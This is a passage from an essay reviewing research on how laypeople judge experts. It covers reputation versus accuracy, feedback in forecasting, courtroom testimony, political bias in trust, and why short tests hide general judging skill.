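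Knowing the field may not help much with that harder choice. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers estimated the chances that other scientists would get the same results when they repeated published laboratory experiments. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate for studies in their own specialty (0.61, compared with 0.52 elsewhere, on a scale where lower is better), though the difference could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own specialty, where 63% of their forecasts gave at least a 75% chance of success, compared with 51% elsewhere. They were judging studies rather than people, but someone who judges an expert by the quality of her work could make the same mistake.

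### What esteem is worth

Joan could also rely on what experts think of one another. In Huang's computer model, experts were bad at identifying the best among themselves. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether real experts do better.

In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people who worked in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology briefly described their careers to each other. Some were newcomers and others had decades of experience. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on factual questions about the workshop's topic. After that they answered five to ten such questions, discussed the answers as a group and answered again in private.

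The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.85, and the agreement was strong even in workshops where most people had just met. The ratings also correlated with years of experience in every workshop, at between 0.49 and 0.84.

Esteem was a much worse guide to accuracy. Before the discussion, the more esteemed experts were more accurate in four workshops and less accurate in two. None of the correlations was statistically significant in either round. Burgman and colleagues concluded that people can identify the best performers only by testing them, not by their status.

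That is a little too strong. With 20 people in a workshop, a correlation must be about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one. Averaged across the six workshops and weighted by their size, the correlation between esteem and accuracy is about 0.18 both before and after the discussion, though even that might be due to chance. If it is real and both measures are normally distributed, someone who always believed the more esteemed of two experts would back the more accurate one about 56% of the time. This is better than chance, but much worse than most people would expect of a distinguished reputation.

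*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar test with 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Those who called themselves "Dr" or "Professor" did not perform clearly differently from the others, and age, employer and previous work as an expert adviser made no clear difference either. But there was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, so publications may be a more useful sign than titles.

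Both studies compare people who already work in a field. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do, so Joan would still be wise to ask a surgeon rather than a bus driver. The test questions may also have been unfair to some experts. In *Expertise in the Field Fades in the Lab*, experts made consistent predictions in their normal work but were much less consistent on a laboratory exercise with the same logical structure. They may not have tried as hard or been able to apply their skill to an abstract problem.

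A weak sign is more useful for choosing a group than for choosing one person. In the workshops, the average of everyone's answers after the discussion was usually about as accurate as the most esteemed participant's answers, or more accurate. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, recommend using whatever weak signs are available, such as one round of past results, to pick about five people and then averaging their answers, so that one expert's mistake can do less damage. Joan could do this with economists if she could find five of them, but not when choosing between an operation and a year of physiotherapy, because those options can't be averaged.

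### Where experience makes experts

Experience helps more in some fields than in others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used this to explain why psychologists disagreed about how good experts were. Researchers who studied judgement and decisions found that experts made serious mistakes, but they had mostly looked at people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Experts impressed the researchers who studied thinking and memory, who had mostly looked at fields like physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied.

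A reader's notes on the article, *competence in experts summary*, list the features he thought allow experts to do well, including predictable problems, repeated tasks, feedback and decisions about things rather than behaviour. According to a comment on the notes, he also thought fields could acquire these features as they improved. So an experienced doctor in 1774 might have had little real expertise, while one today has a great deal.

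Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying how experienced people such as firefighters make good decisions quickly, but they agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on whether the expert's environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns.

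Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They have reliable evidence, such as air pressure and wind patterns, and when they forecast rain for tomorrow, they find out within a day whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had said there was a 90% chance of rain. By contrast, when people in general say they are 90% sure, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

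People who forecast political events years ahead meet neither condition very well. Each event has its own causes, so there are few similar cases to learn from. The results come late, and people can argue about what they mean. Larrick and Feiler report that political pundits are only marginally better than novices at predicting events.

How often experts make forecasts, and how soon the results are known, affects how well an outsider can use their track records. If one forecaster is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and another is right about 60%, each would need to make about 120 forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of being ahead. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day can reach that number in four months. Someone who makes ten forecasts a year about events ten years away would need twelve years to make them and another ten to see how the last ones turned out.

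A short record can even make a worse forecaster look better. Larrick and Feiler describe a study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, which found that economists whose extreme predictions came true did much worse than others on later predictions. This makes sense if people who make wild guesses are occasionally right. Joan might well have heard of such an economist because of one famous success, and she would be wrong to trust him because of it.

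The two conditions can also hold for one part of an expert's job but not another. According to Larrick and Feiler, a financial analyst can become good at estimating what a company is worth now, but hardly anyone can reliably predict how its share price will change. So even if Joan knows that someone is an expert in finance, she still has to find out which financial tasks he is good at.

The usual signs of expertise, such as experience, therefore can't be equally valid in every field. Twenty years of forecasting tomorrow's rain should make someone very good at it, but the same experience with elections might only make them more confident. In any field, Joan can still ask what feedback an expert gets, as the guide for effective altruists recommended.

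However, this question is better for judging fields than for judging the people in them. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, an analysis of temperature and rain forecasts, found much larger differences between the forecasting tasks than between the forecasters. Someone who trusted weather forecasters and doubted political pundits would be right about both fields even if she couldn't tell a good forecaster from a bad one. That is a useful general skill, but it wouldn't help her choose between two surgeons who had both had thousands of patients.

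### Standing next to a whale

People also judge expertise by signs that are easy to fake. In *Close is clever! Spatial proximity shapes expertise attribution*, Friedrich and Linne (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people think someone knows more about an object because he is standing near it.

In the first study, 269 participants in Germany looked at pictures of seven people and rated how much each one knew about various subjects, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants saw the people alone, and the other half saw each person with an object, such as a construction plan. The object raised the average rating for the matching subject from 4.36 to 5.84. The effect size (η²) was 0.51, so the object accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings analyzed.

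That result may be reasonable, since people with construction plans probably know more about architecture than most. The second experiment tested distance alone. All 98 participants saw people with a car, a robot, a barrel of nuclear waste and a dead whale. Some participants saw the person right beside the object, and others saw the two at opposite edges of the picture. Ratings averaged 5.28 when they were close together and 4.87 when they were far apart. This effect was much smaller, with an η² of 0.04, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

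The fourth experiment, in which a woman recommended a vacuum cleaner or advised against it, did not confirm the effect. Participants who saw her beside the vacuum cleaner did not rate her as significantly more expert. Her advice seemed to influence opinions of the vacuum cleaner more when she stood close to it, but the evidence for that was also weak. Friedrich and Linne suggest that the expertise ratings may not have differed because participants had to give their own opinion of the vacuum cleaner first.

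So the presence of an object makes a large difference to how expert someone seems, while their exact distance from it makes a small difference at most. Nobody measured whether the people in the pictures knew anything about whales, so the experiments can't show how often this sign misleads people. Friedrich and Linne point out that a real expert on hazardous materials might keep her distance from them. Anyone can also pose beside a model of a spine, so Joan should ignore the model when she chooses a surgeon.

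In the first experiment, a dog in the picture made someone seem to know about dogs, but there was little sign that it made them seem knowledgeable about cats. Adults, like the children who met the dog expert, apparently don't assume that someone who knows one subject also knows related ones.

### Judging experts in court

Jurors have to do what Joan does, but they can't ask for a third opinion or come back in a year to see who was right. In *Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts*, Martire, Neal and colleagues (2025) review the psychology of expertise and compare it with how courts evaluate experts. They conclude that jurors and other laypeople in court know too little to analyse the evidence, that experts find it hard to explain their methods to them, and that court procedures limit how closely anyone can question the experts. They think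 these problems contribute to wrongful convictions.

Martire, Neal and colleagues suggest distinguishing "show-it" from "know-it" performances, according to how visible, measurable and immediate the results are. A pianist's concert is a show-it performance, while a pathologist's estimate of when someone died is a know-it performance, because the jury hears the conclusion but can't see whether it is right. They recommend more care with know-it experts, including asking whether the method works at all and whether it works when this expert uses it.

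Citing the review, Martire and van Golde (2026) say in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* that courts seem to pay more attention to an expert's seniority, experience, professional reputation and previous appearances in court. In *Rethinking expert opinion evidence*, Martire and Edmond call such legal tests somewhat crude and argue that courts should use scientific criteria instead. The workshops give a reason to agree, because reputation and experience went together there, and neither colleagues nor outsiders could have used reputation to find the most accurate people.

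Some forensic fields may have no good experts for laypeople to identify by these signs. Towler (2018), in *Are forensic scientists experts*, describes a report on seven forensic disciplines by a council of scientific advisers to the US president. In five of them, including the comparison of bite marks, hair and footwear, the council found little evidence that practitioners could reliably link a sample to its source. A long career in one of these five fields could bring an examiner seniority without improving their accuracy.

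Jurors may also lack the information they need to do better. Martire and van Golde examined the reports and testimony of eleven prosecution experts in an Australian murder case that ended in a conviction in 2013. Ten gave details of their training or experience. Only three gave any information about how well they performed the kind of task they were testifying about, and only one gave any about whether other experts would agree. This was a single case, so other trials may be better or worse, and part of the trial transcript was missing.

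One of those three was a bloodstain analyst, who had mentioned passing a practical assessment. During cross-examination, the analyst classified some stains in front of the court, giving the jury a rare chance to see how an expert performed. The analyst then accepted that some of the earlier classifications in the case had been wrong.

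## What politics does to judgements of expertise

If judging experts is one skill that works in every field, it should also work on divisive subjects. Someone who can spot a well-informed skincare expert should be able to spot a well-informed researcher on abortion, even if she dislikes the researcher's conclusions. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) tested this in three studies of American adults, reported in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*.

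### Before the expert takes a side

The first study asked 208 people, split about equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives, what they would look for in an expert. Each person considered three of six topics, which included three divisive ones (abortion, homelessness and police brutality) along with nutrition, skincare and stock investments. For each topic, people rated how relevant 18 attributes were, from education to height. Personal experience, intelligence and moral character came near the top, ahead of a relevant degree or awards from other experts. People said an expert's party mattered little, though they gave it more weight on topics they thought were politicised or that touched their moral convictions.

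People don't always know what sways them, so the second study tested how they reacted to biographies. Another 498 people each read about six invented experts, one for each topic. The researchers varied seven attributes independently and at random, so an expert could have a relevant degree but little experience, or the reverse. This let the researchers work out how much each attribute added to trust on its own.

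| What the biography gave the expert | Rise in trust, in standard deviations | Where this would put an average expert, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Long research on the topic | 0.54 | Above 71 |
| A relevant degree | 0.53 | Above 70 |
| Recognition from other experts | 0.41 | Above 66 |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 | Above 56 |
| A degree from a famous university | 0.11 | Above 54 |
| Many followers on social media | 0.09 | Above 54 |

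The last column assumes that trust follows a bell curve. The three signs that most philosophers would recommend had the largest effects. Personal experience had a much smaller effect than people's answers in the first study would suggest. Some topics also had their own signs. For advice on stocks, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance rather than classics.

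A divisive topic therefore didn't stop people from noticing good signs. But these biographies didn't tell readers what the expert thought about the topic.

### When the expert takes a side

In the third study, 1,776 people, about half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, each read a biography of an invented researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. One version of the researcher had studied medicine and worked on the subject ever since. The other had studied mechanical engineering, spent ten years at a consulting company and taken up the subject only three years before the book came out. The biography described the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, or left out the researcher's views.

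Güngör and colleagues compared the effects using generalised eta squared, the share of the variation in trust that goes with one factor, excluding variation from the other factors they varied. It was 0.075 for qualifications and 0.195 for the researcher's views, or 2.6 times as much. Because the measure uses squared differences, the contrast looks bigger than it does on the seven-point trust scale, where qualifications added about one point and allies were trusted about two points more than opponents.

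People trusted an unqualified researcher who shared their views (5.05) about as much as a qualified one whose views they didn't know (4.92). They trusted a qualified researcher who disagreed with them (4.01) about as much as an unqualified one whose views they didn't know (3.98). Pro-life and pro-choice participants did not differ detectably in how strongly they favoured their own side.

Qualifications raised trust by roughly the same amount whether the researcher was an ally, an opponent or neither. In signal detection terms, politics seems to have moved people's cut-off for trusting someone without making them worse at telling qualified researchers from unqualified ones within each camp.

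Moving the cut-off can still lead to bad choices when the experts come from different camps. Suppose people had to choose between a qualified and an unqualified researcher, and the ratings followed bell curves with the averages and spreads found in the study. If neither researcher stated a view, people would choose the qualified one about 68% of the time. If the qualified one disagreed with them and the unqualified one agreed, that would fall to about 32%. These are rough estimates, because each participant rated only one researcher.

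The study probably shows the effect of politics near its strongest, because most Americans already have an opinion on abortion. Güngör and colleagues accept that expertise might matter more than politics on less contested subjects. But they also made the gap in qualifications unusually wide, and people might not penalise a chemist who writes about medicine as much as they penalised the engineer.

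An earlier experiment found a similar effect on questions that are more clearly factual. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was planning to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste disposal or laws that let people carry concealed guns. The friend wanted to know whether the book's author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author always had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, and only the author's position on the issue varied.

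When the author wrote that climate change was real, dangerous and caused by humans, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called the author an expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. People split in a similar way over nuclear waste and guns. If people count only those who agree with them as experts, each side will sincerely believe that most experts are on its side. That could help explain why so many Americans failed Anderson's easy test of finding out what climate scientists think. But every author in this experiment had excellent credentials, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would still have noticed poor ones.

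### Politics and meaningless shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether politics would affect people's judgements of who is good at sorting shapes. An expert's political views have nothing to do with that skill, whereas her views on abortion might at least seem relevant to how well she understands abortion.

American participants guessed whether each of a series of coloured shapes was a "blap". No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so participants could not learn to recognise them and were right about half the time. After each guess, they saw the answer of one of four computer programs, which were presented as other people, and then found out the correct answer. Between guesses, they answered political questions and saw the same program's answers. Two programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In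 each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%.

This is nearly a pure test of whether laypeople can use a track record. Participants knew nothing about blaps, the sources had no credentials, and each source agreed with the participant's own guesses only about half the time. Participants saw each source classify 20 shapes, which gave anyone who kept count good evidence of how accurate the source was. A score of 16 out of 20 is about 47 times as likely from someone who is right 80% of the time as from someone who is guessing.

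Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each one, they chose which of two sources to hear from and could change their answer afterwards. They expected a bonus for doing well. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, and 97 and 101 people completed it.

| Source | Share of choices | Rated competence, out of 100 | Answers changed when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, 80% accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
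| Ally, 50% accurate | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Opponent, 80% accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Opponent, 50% accurate | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

The first figure in each cell is from the first experiment. Participants with no preference would have chosen each source 25% of the time. In the first experiment, they chose the accurate opponent significantly less often than the ally who was guessing. In the second, the difference went the same way but could have been due to chance.

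In the first experiment, being right 30 percentage points more often raised a source's competence rating by only six or seven points, while sharing the participant's politics raised it by twelve or thirteen. Participants' trust in sources who shared their politics extended to judgements about shapes, without any of the institutions that spread trust in Levy's account.

The results for final answers are less discouraging. People changed their answers more often for allies overall, but the accurate opponent persuaded them at least as often as the ally who guessed. However, Zhang and Rand (2023) point out in *Sincere or motivated?* that participants chose whom to hear from, so the occasions when they listened to opponents and to allies may have differed. A fair comparison would assign the source at random.

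The method may also have exaggerated the effect of politics. Before the main task, participants had to identify which sources were more similar to them, and only those who got at least eleven of twelve comparisons right could continue. This removed 37% of people from the first experiment and 46% from the second. Participants did not have to pass an equivalent test on which sources were good at shapes. Those who remained had therefore paid close attention to politics, and they had just answered twelve questions about similarity when they rated the sources' competence.

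### Loyalty or an honest mistake

These results may mean that people can judge experts but loyalty outweighs the skill. They may also mean that there is no general skill, and people judge well only until something they care about interferes. The studies fit the first reading better in one respect. Güngör's participants responded to qualifications among opponents as well as allies, and Marks's participants rated the accurate source higher in both camps. These differences should have disappeared if politics had destroyed the ability.

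Marks's participants mistakenly thought the guessing ally was more competent than the accurate opponent, so "outweighed by loyalty" doesn't describe them well. It suggests that people know an opponent is better informed and side with the ally anyway. Statistically, their competence ratings accounted for part of the effect of politics on whom they chose and all of its effect on whether they changed their answers. Perhaps people judge competence by political agreement, much as they judge it by a degree, but agreement is a poor guide.

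Zhang and Rand designed an experiment to separate loyalty from honest error. They had 3,206 American Democrats and Republicans rate the truth of ten news headlines about non-political subjects such as diets. Each person then saw a rating from someone who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020, and could revise their own. This rating always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so the advice was equally good whichever party it came from. Some participants could earn up to one cent for an accurate final rating, and others up to ten dollars.

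If people ignore political opponents because agreeing with them is unpleasant, a larger reward should make them do it less, but it shouldn't matter if they think opponents are worse at the task. Zhang and Rand expected a larger reward to reduce the bias, but their results fit the second explanation. With a one-cent reward, Democrats moved 69% less towards a Republican's rating than towards a Democrat's, and raising the reward to ten dollars didn't significantly narrow the gap. Republicans showed no clear bias with either reward.

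Their beliefs followed the same pattern. Democrats were fairly confident that Democrats would be better at rating headlines, while Republicans favoured their own side much less. The two parties actually did almost equally well. When participants learned that the other party had won 17 of 20 comparisons, they became about 19 percentage points more inclined to think it was better, which suggests that they were not merely defending their side.

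Ten dollars may be too little to overcome real hostility, as Zhang and Rand acknowledge, and they tested only one task. They also didn't test whether people who had corrected their beliefs then took more advice from opponents. Still, their result suggests why Marks's participants did so badly despite having good evidence: they had to keep count of four sources over many rounds, while Zhang and Rand's participants saw a plain score. If Joan dislikes an economist's party, she might judge him more fairly from a count of his correct forecasts than from her memory of hearing him on the radio.

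None of these experiments shows whether the people who judged well on one subject also judged well on others. In Güngör's third study, each person judged only one researcher. Politics can sway people on average while hardly affecting some of them. People with stronger moral convictions, more confidence in their views and a stronger belief that those views were superior favoured their allies more, but they noticed qualifications just as well as everyone else.

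### When distrust is reasonable

Politics can mislead laypeople, but an expert's politics can also help them judge how far to trust him. Goldman told laypeople to consider experts' interests and biases, and a political commitment can be a bias. If Joan's economist advises the governing party, she has good reason to be careful when he praises its budget.

In *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, Young and de-Wit (2025) worked out how careful she should be. In their model, an impartial expert tells the truth and an impartial non-expert answers at random. A biased source says whatever helps their side, however much they know.

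Suppose Joan has no idea whether a new government policy will help the economy. An economist says it will, and Joan thinks there is an 80% chance that he is an expert. If she is sure he is impartial, she should expect him to praise a good policy 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so his praise should raise her confidence that the policy will help from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose she thinks there is also a 50% chance that he backs the government regardless of the policy. He would then praise a good policy 95% of the time and a bad one 55% of the time, so his praise should raise her confidence only to 63%. If she instead thinks there is a 50% chance that he backs the opposition, his praise should raise it to 90% again, because a biased opponent would never have praised the policy. Two reasonable people who disagree about which side he is on can therefore draw very different conclusions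 from the same praise.

People reason roughly in this way when they have no side of their own. Young and de‐Wit had 145 British participants read about sources in an invented country and estimate what a listener should believe. On average, their answers were within 10 percentage points of the model's predictions for every kind of source. In a second experiment, with 724 people, participants thought a newspaper was more biased and less expert when its claims contradicted neutral evidence. They also found the newspaper's second claim more persuasive if it went against the side its first claim had favoured.

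If Joan is confident in her own view, an expert's disagreement is also evidence that the expert is bad. Suppose she is 90% sure she is right, and a researcher is equally likely to be sound or a quack. A sound researcher is right 90% of the time, while a quack guesses and is right half the time. If the researcher agrees with her, she should become 62% confident that he is sound. If he disagrees, she should drop to 26%. If she were only 60% sure of her view, those figures would be 54% and 46%. So the finding that confident people favour their allies more looks like tribalism, but careful reasoning would lead them to do the same. This defends them only if their confidence was already justified, and in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers it is not.

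Two results are hard to explain in this way. In Young and de‐Wit's model, qualifications should matter less when a source is probably biased, because a biased source ignores what they know. With the numbers above, a researcher who had only a 20% chance of being an expert would raise Joan's confidence to 60% if he was impartial and 53% if she suspected him of backing the government. Expertise would add 30 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. Güngör and colleagues did not find that the effect of expertise shrank like this, although they measured trust in the researcher rather than belief in a claim. They also found that people thought a researcher's academic background was more relevant to abortion when the researcher shared their view, even though agreement doesn't change how relevant a degree in mechanical engineering is. This effect was much smaller than the effect on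 trust, so it might account for only a little of the bias.

Evidence on scientists who post about politics is mixed. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed invented academic profiles, with political posts based on real ones, to 1,700 Americans. On average, people found politically neutral scientists the most credible, rating strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible and strongly Democratic ones 11% less. People applied this seemingly sensible caution about agendas unevenly. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. Seniority and a post at a highly ranked institution still raised credibility, as good signs of expertise did in Güngör's studies.

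DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether suspicion of political bias makes the same AI adviser less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Among people given no warning about bias, agreement with their original belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

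People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison think these people were defending their party, but someone who has heard that an adviser is biased also has good reason to test its arguments harder. The warning had a similar effect whether or not the person's party tends to hold the belief, which is a little easier to explain as distrust of the source than as defence of party doctrine. Whatever their reasons, the warning left them further from what most economists think.

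### Telling caution from loyalty

An experiment could separate caution from loyalty by varying both who makes a claim and whom it helps. Cautious and loyal listeners both doubt an opponent who makes the usual claims for the other side, so researchers can't distinguish them using only such claims. The two kinds of listener should react differently to allies, and to claims that help neither side.

| Who speaks, and what the claim does | A listener who is cautious about bias | A listener who is loyal to a party |
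|---|---|---|
| An opponent, whose claim helps the opponent's side | Doubts it | Doubts it |
| An ally, whose claim helps their shared side | Doubts it | Believes it |
| An ally, whose claim hurts their shared side | Believes it | Doubts it |
| An opponent or an ally, whose claim helps neither side | Trusts both equally | Trusts the ally more |

The researchers would also have to ask participants beforehand how competent and how biased they thought each source was. Otherwise, someone who honestly but wrongly believed that her own side was better informed would seem to be choosing it out of loyalty. Showing everyone the sources' scores on past questions would reduce such mistakes. Paying for accuracy, as Zhang and Rand did, would mean that participants earned less if loyalty led them to a worse source. Any preference for allies that remained under these conditions would be hard to call reasonable.

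Another approach, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation*, is to assign people to a new group. The 1,400 Americans in the experiment were more likely to accept information that suited their assigned group. They had no past experience of the group to learn from, so knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The result is evidence of some real loyalty, though the participants were judging information rather than choosing experts.

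Marks's shapes belong in the bottom row of the table, because no party gains if a shape is a blap. Caution about political bias therefore can't explain why participants preferred their political allies' judgements about shapes. They may have been loyal, or they may have sincerely thought that people with sensible politics are sensible about everything. That belief would be a crude version of Yudkowsky's method of finding good judges, with the participants' own politics as the anchor.

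## Whether people who judge well in one field judge well in others

The participants who trusted their political allies to sort shapes may have assumed that people who are sensible about one subject are sensible about others. A similar assumption is that people who judge experts well in one field judge them well in others. Researchers could test this by having the same people choose between experts in many fields.

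### The ideal study

Suppose researchers pick six fields, such as surgery, tax, nutrition, car repair, structural engineering and weather forecasting. In each field, they measure the accuracy of several experts by asking them hundreds of questions with known answers. They then show participants two experts at a time from the same field and ask which is more accurate. Participants could read the experts' explanations, look up their careers or see a few of their past predictions. Trusting everybody wouldn't help a participant, because each choice is between a more accurate expert and a less accurate one.

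The researchers would also test participants' intelligence, general knowledge and knowledge of each field, so that they could rule these out as explanations if the same people did well in every field. A second round with new experts some months later would show whether the ability lasts.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that shows whether people who judge experts well in one field also judge them well in others. Bower and colleagues had each evaluator judge informants in four subjects, but eight choices per subject are too few to show who judges well.

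The closest work with adults may be on how people choose their advisers. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments using perception or general knowledge tasks. Participants got to know advisers who differed in accuracy, in how often they agreed with the participant, or both, and then chose whom to hear from. When participants learned the right answers as they went along, they overwhelmingly preferred an accurate adviser to an agreeable one. Without the answers, their preferences varied widely.

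When participants see the answers, nearly everyone chooses well, so these cases are little help in finding a general skill. Participants differ widely when they don't see the answers, which is more promising, but they may not differ in skill. Someone who always picks the adviser who agrees with her is using Kitcher's direct calibration, so her results will depend on how much she knows about the subject. If a study tested her only on subjects she knew, she would seem to have a general skill for choosing advisers.

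### Why a short test can hide a general skill

Suppose people choose the better expert 70% of the time on average. Their true accuracy, meaning the share they would get right over thousands of choices, has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of people are between 65% and 75%. Each person makes eight choices in a field. Most of the variation in their scores will be luck:

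1. The variance of true accuracy is 5 × 5 = 25.
2. For a single choice by someone who is right 70% of the time, luck adds a variance of 70 × 30 = 2,100. The average for the whole group is slightly lower, 2,075, because people's true accuracy differs.
3. Averaging over eight choices divides the variance from luck by eight, which leaves 259.
4. The reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people, is 25 / (25 + 259), or about 0.09.
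5. The expected correlation between scores in two fields is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If exactly the same people are good in both fields, the true correlation is 1 and the scores will correlate at about 0.09.

A reliability of 0.8 requires the variance from luck to fall to a quarter of the real variance, or 6.25. That takes 2,075 / 6.25, or about 330 choices in each field. Fewer choices would be enough if people differed more.

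| Choices per field | Correlation between two fields if the skill is perfectly general and true accuracy varies by 5 points | The same if it varies by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 330 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In this example, the people who are good at judging surgeons are exactly the people who are good at judging economists. But a researcher who found a correlation of 0.09 would probably conclude that good judges of surgeons are hardly better than anyone else at judging economists. With eight choices per field, the study would need about 1,000 participants just to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the correlation from zero.

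The researcher could try to correct for the low reliability by dividing the observed correlation by it, but this also magnifies the margin of error. With 1,000 participants, an observed correlation of 0.05 would become 0.57, with a margin of error of about 0.7 either way, so the true correlation could be anything from zero to one.

Short tests are just as bad at picking out individuals. Under the same assumptions, someone who got all eight choices right would have an expected true accuracy of only about 73%, three points above average. Joan's three good decisions in one month are even weaker evidence of good judgment.

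A weak test of knowledge causes the opposite mistake. Suppose general knowledge correlates at 0.6 with people's skill at judging surgeons and at 0.6 with their skill at judging economists. If the two skills have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.36. Controlling for a perfect measure of general knowledge would reduce that correlation to zero, but controlling for a short quiz with a reliability of 0.5 would leave a correlation of 0.22, which researchers might mistake for a special ability to judge experts.

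The ideal study would take each participant more than sixteen hours, assuming 330 choices in each of six fields and half a minute per choice. Researchers could shorten it by choosing pairs of experts that only good judges can tell apart, or by using statistical methods that account for luck in each person's score.

### Children who took the same test twice

Young children have taken tests that resemble a simple version of this study. In *Individual Differences in Children’s Preference to Learn From a Confident Informant*, Juteau, Cossette and colleagues (2019) showed 48 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women who contradicted each other, for example about which continent a bird came from. One always spoke confidently, while the other shrugged and hesitated. Each child decided four times which woman was right, then took exactly the same test again, usually about a week later.

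The children's two scores correlated at 0.41. In a second experiment, 50 children aged three to five took two tests in one sitting, one about animals and one about food, with different speakers in each. The correlation was lower, at 0.24, and the data were compatible with a true correlation of zero.

These figures are weak evidence that a child's way of choosing whom to believe barely carries over from animals to food, because four questions make a very short test. If every child had had the same 65% chance of siding with the confident woman on each question about animals, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.95. The actual figure was 0.97, so nearly all of the variation could have been luck. A correlation of 0.24 is, if anything, higher than one would expect from such a test.

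Juteau and colleagues consider three explanations: the test may be unreliable, children's preferences may change from one occasion to the next, or children may hardly differ from each other. They also report that in related work with speakers who had been right or wrong before, changing the order in which the speakers appeared disrupted children's performance. A longer test could separate the explanations, but few four-year-olds would complete 330 questions.

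Preferring confident speakers isn't quite a skill, either, since confident people are often wrong. A child who always believed them would be consistent across fields but would judge well only in those where confident people tend to be knowledgeable.

### Judging strangers

Joan has to judge a surgeon she has just met, so research on how accurately people judge strangers is relevant to her. Tests of how accurately people judge others' emotions, intentions, traits and truthfulness correlate with one another at only 0.19 on average. The low correlation could mean that these are mostly separate skills, or that the tests are poor.

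Earlier studies found an average correlation of 0.09 between accuracy about personality and accuracy about emotions. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* (Jaksic and Schlegel, 2020) gives a reason to think the tests partly explain this low figure, since most of those studies asked each participant to judge only a few people. Jaksic and Schlegel had 121 participants rate 30 strangers on eight traits, including intelligence, empathy and cooperativeness. Participants saw each stranger in a photograph, a silent 30-second video or a video with sound, and the researchers compared the ratings with the strangers' own questionnaires and reasoning tests. The participants also watched 83 clips of actors and named the emotion in each.

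People who were better at recognising emotions were also better at telling which strangers had more of a given trait. The correlation was 0.33, or about 0.5 after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. For individual traits, such as extraversion, the average correlation with emotion recognition was only 0.11. Adding up many weak measurements made the connection visible, as expected from the calculation about choosing experts.

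If the corrected figure is right and both abilities follow bell curves, about 67 of every 100 people who are above the median at reading emotions are also above the median at judging personality, compared with 50 if the two abilities were unrelated. The personality test had a reliability of only 0.36, even with 30 strangers and eight traits, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

Participants' accuracy at judging which of a stranger's traits were strongest, such as whether he was more agreeable than extraverted, didn't correlate significantly with emotion recognition. Participants could do well at this by assuming that every stranger had a typical personality, since most people describe themselves as quite agreeable. Similarly, people can get good results by trusting nearly every expert.

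Judging personality is fairly different from judging expertise. The most relevant trait in the study was probably intelligence. Participants judged it better than chance, and those who were good at reading emotions were significantly better at it. But judging intelligence wouldn't help Joan choose between two equally intelligent surgeons who disagree about her back.

Judges' intelligence could partly explain why people who are accurate about one thing tend to be accurate about another. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, combined 38 samples with 2,988 participants and found that intelligence correlated at 0.19 with accuracy about strangers' states and traits. If intelligence correlates at 0.19 with each of two tests, it will by itself produce a correlation of about 0.04 (0.19 × 0.19) between them. The average correlation between the tests is 0.19, so intelligence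 accounts for roughly a fifth of it. Unreliable accuracy tests lower both figures in the same proportion, so they don't change this share. The estimate assumes that averages from different sets of studies apply to the same tests.

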